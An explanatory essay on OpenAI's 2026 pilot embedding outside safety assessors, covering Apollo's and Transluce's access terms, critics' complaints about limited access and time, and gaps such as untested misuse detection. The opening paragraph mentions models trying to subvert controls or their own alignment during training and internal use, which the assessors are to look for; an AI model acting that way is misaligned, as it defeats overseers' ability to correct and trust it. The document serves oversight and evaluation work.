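Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest of the fixed-term placements, in which six people work inside OpenAI for four months. They will look for models trying to subvert controls or their own alignment during training, testing and internal use, and check whether a model's reasoning would reveal such an attempt.

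Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes terms that leave OpenAI with a good deal of control. Transluce's staff get six weeks from early December, with access to selected models, their raw chains of thought and records of earlier tests. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It takes no payment, will report which requests OpenAI refused, and will give the full version of its report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce says this arrangement is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

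In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. Von Arx says this access matters because employees can tell an assessor which questions to ask. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this kind of work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

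Time is also a constraint. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days at OpenAI over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The team had so much material that it delegated much of its analysis to AI agents, which it described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Four months should allow people to read far more of the evidence themselves.

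The larger gap is that the assessors' initial work, according to OpenAI, focuses on models during training and internal use. Mowshowitz (thezvi) adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. He still welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, though he has some doubt about Goodfire, whose role looks to him more like contract work.

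None of the announced assessments covers how well OpenAI detects customers who want help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. An outside team could test this with accounts that the monitoring staff haven't been told about, then publish how many the staff found and how long it took. Outsiders could then estimate what share of such customers OpenAI catches, at least for attacks that testers can imitate, and OpenAI could keep its detection methods secret.
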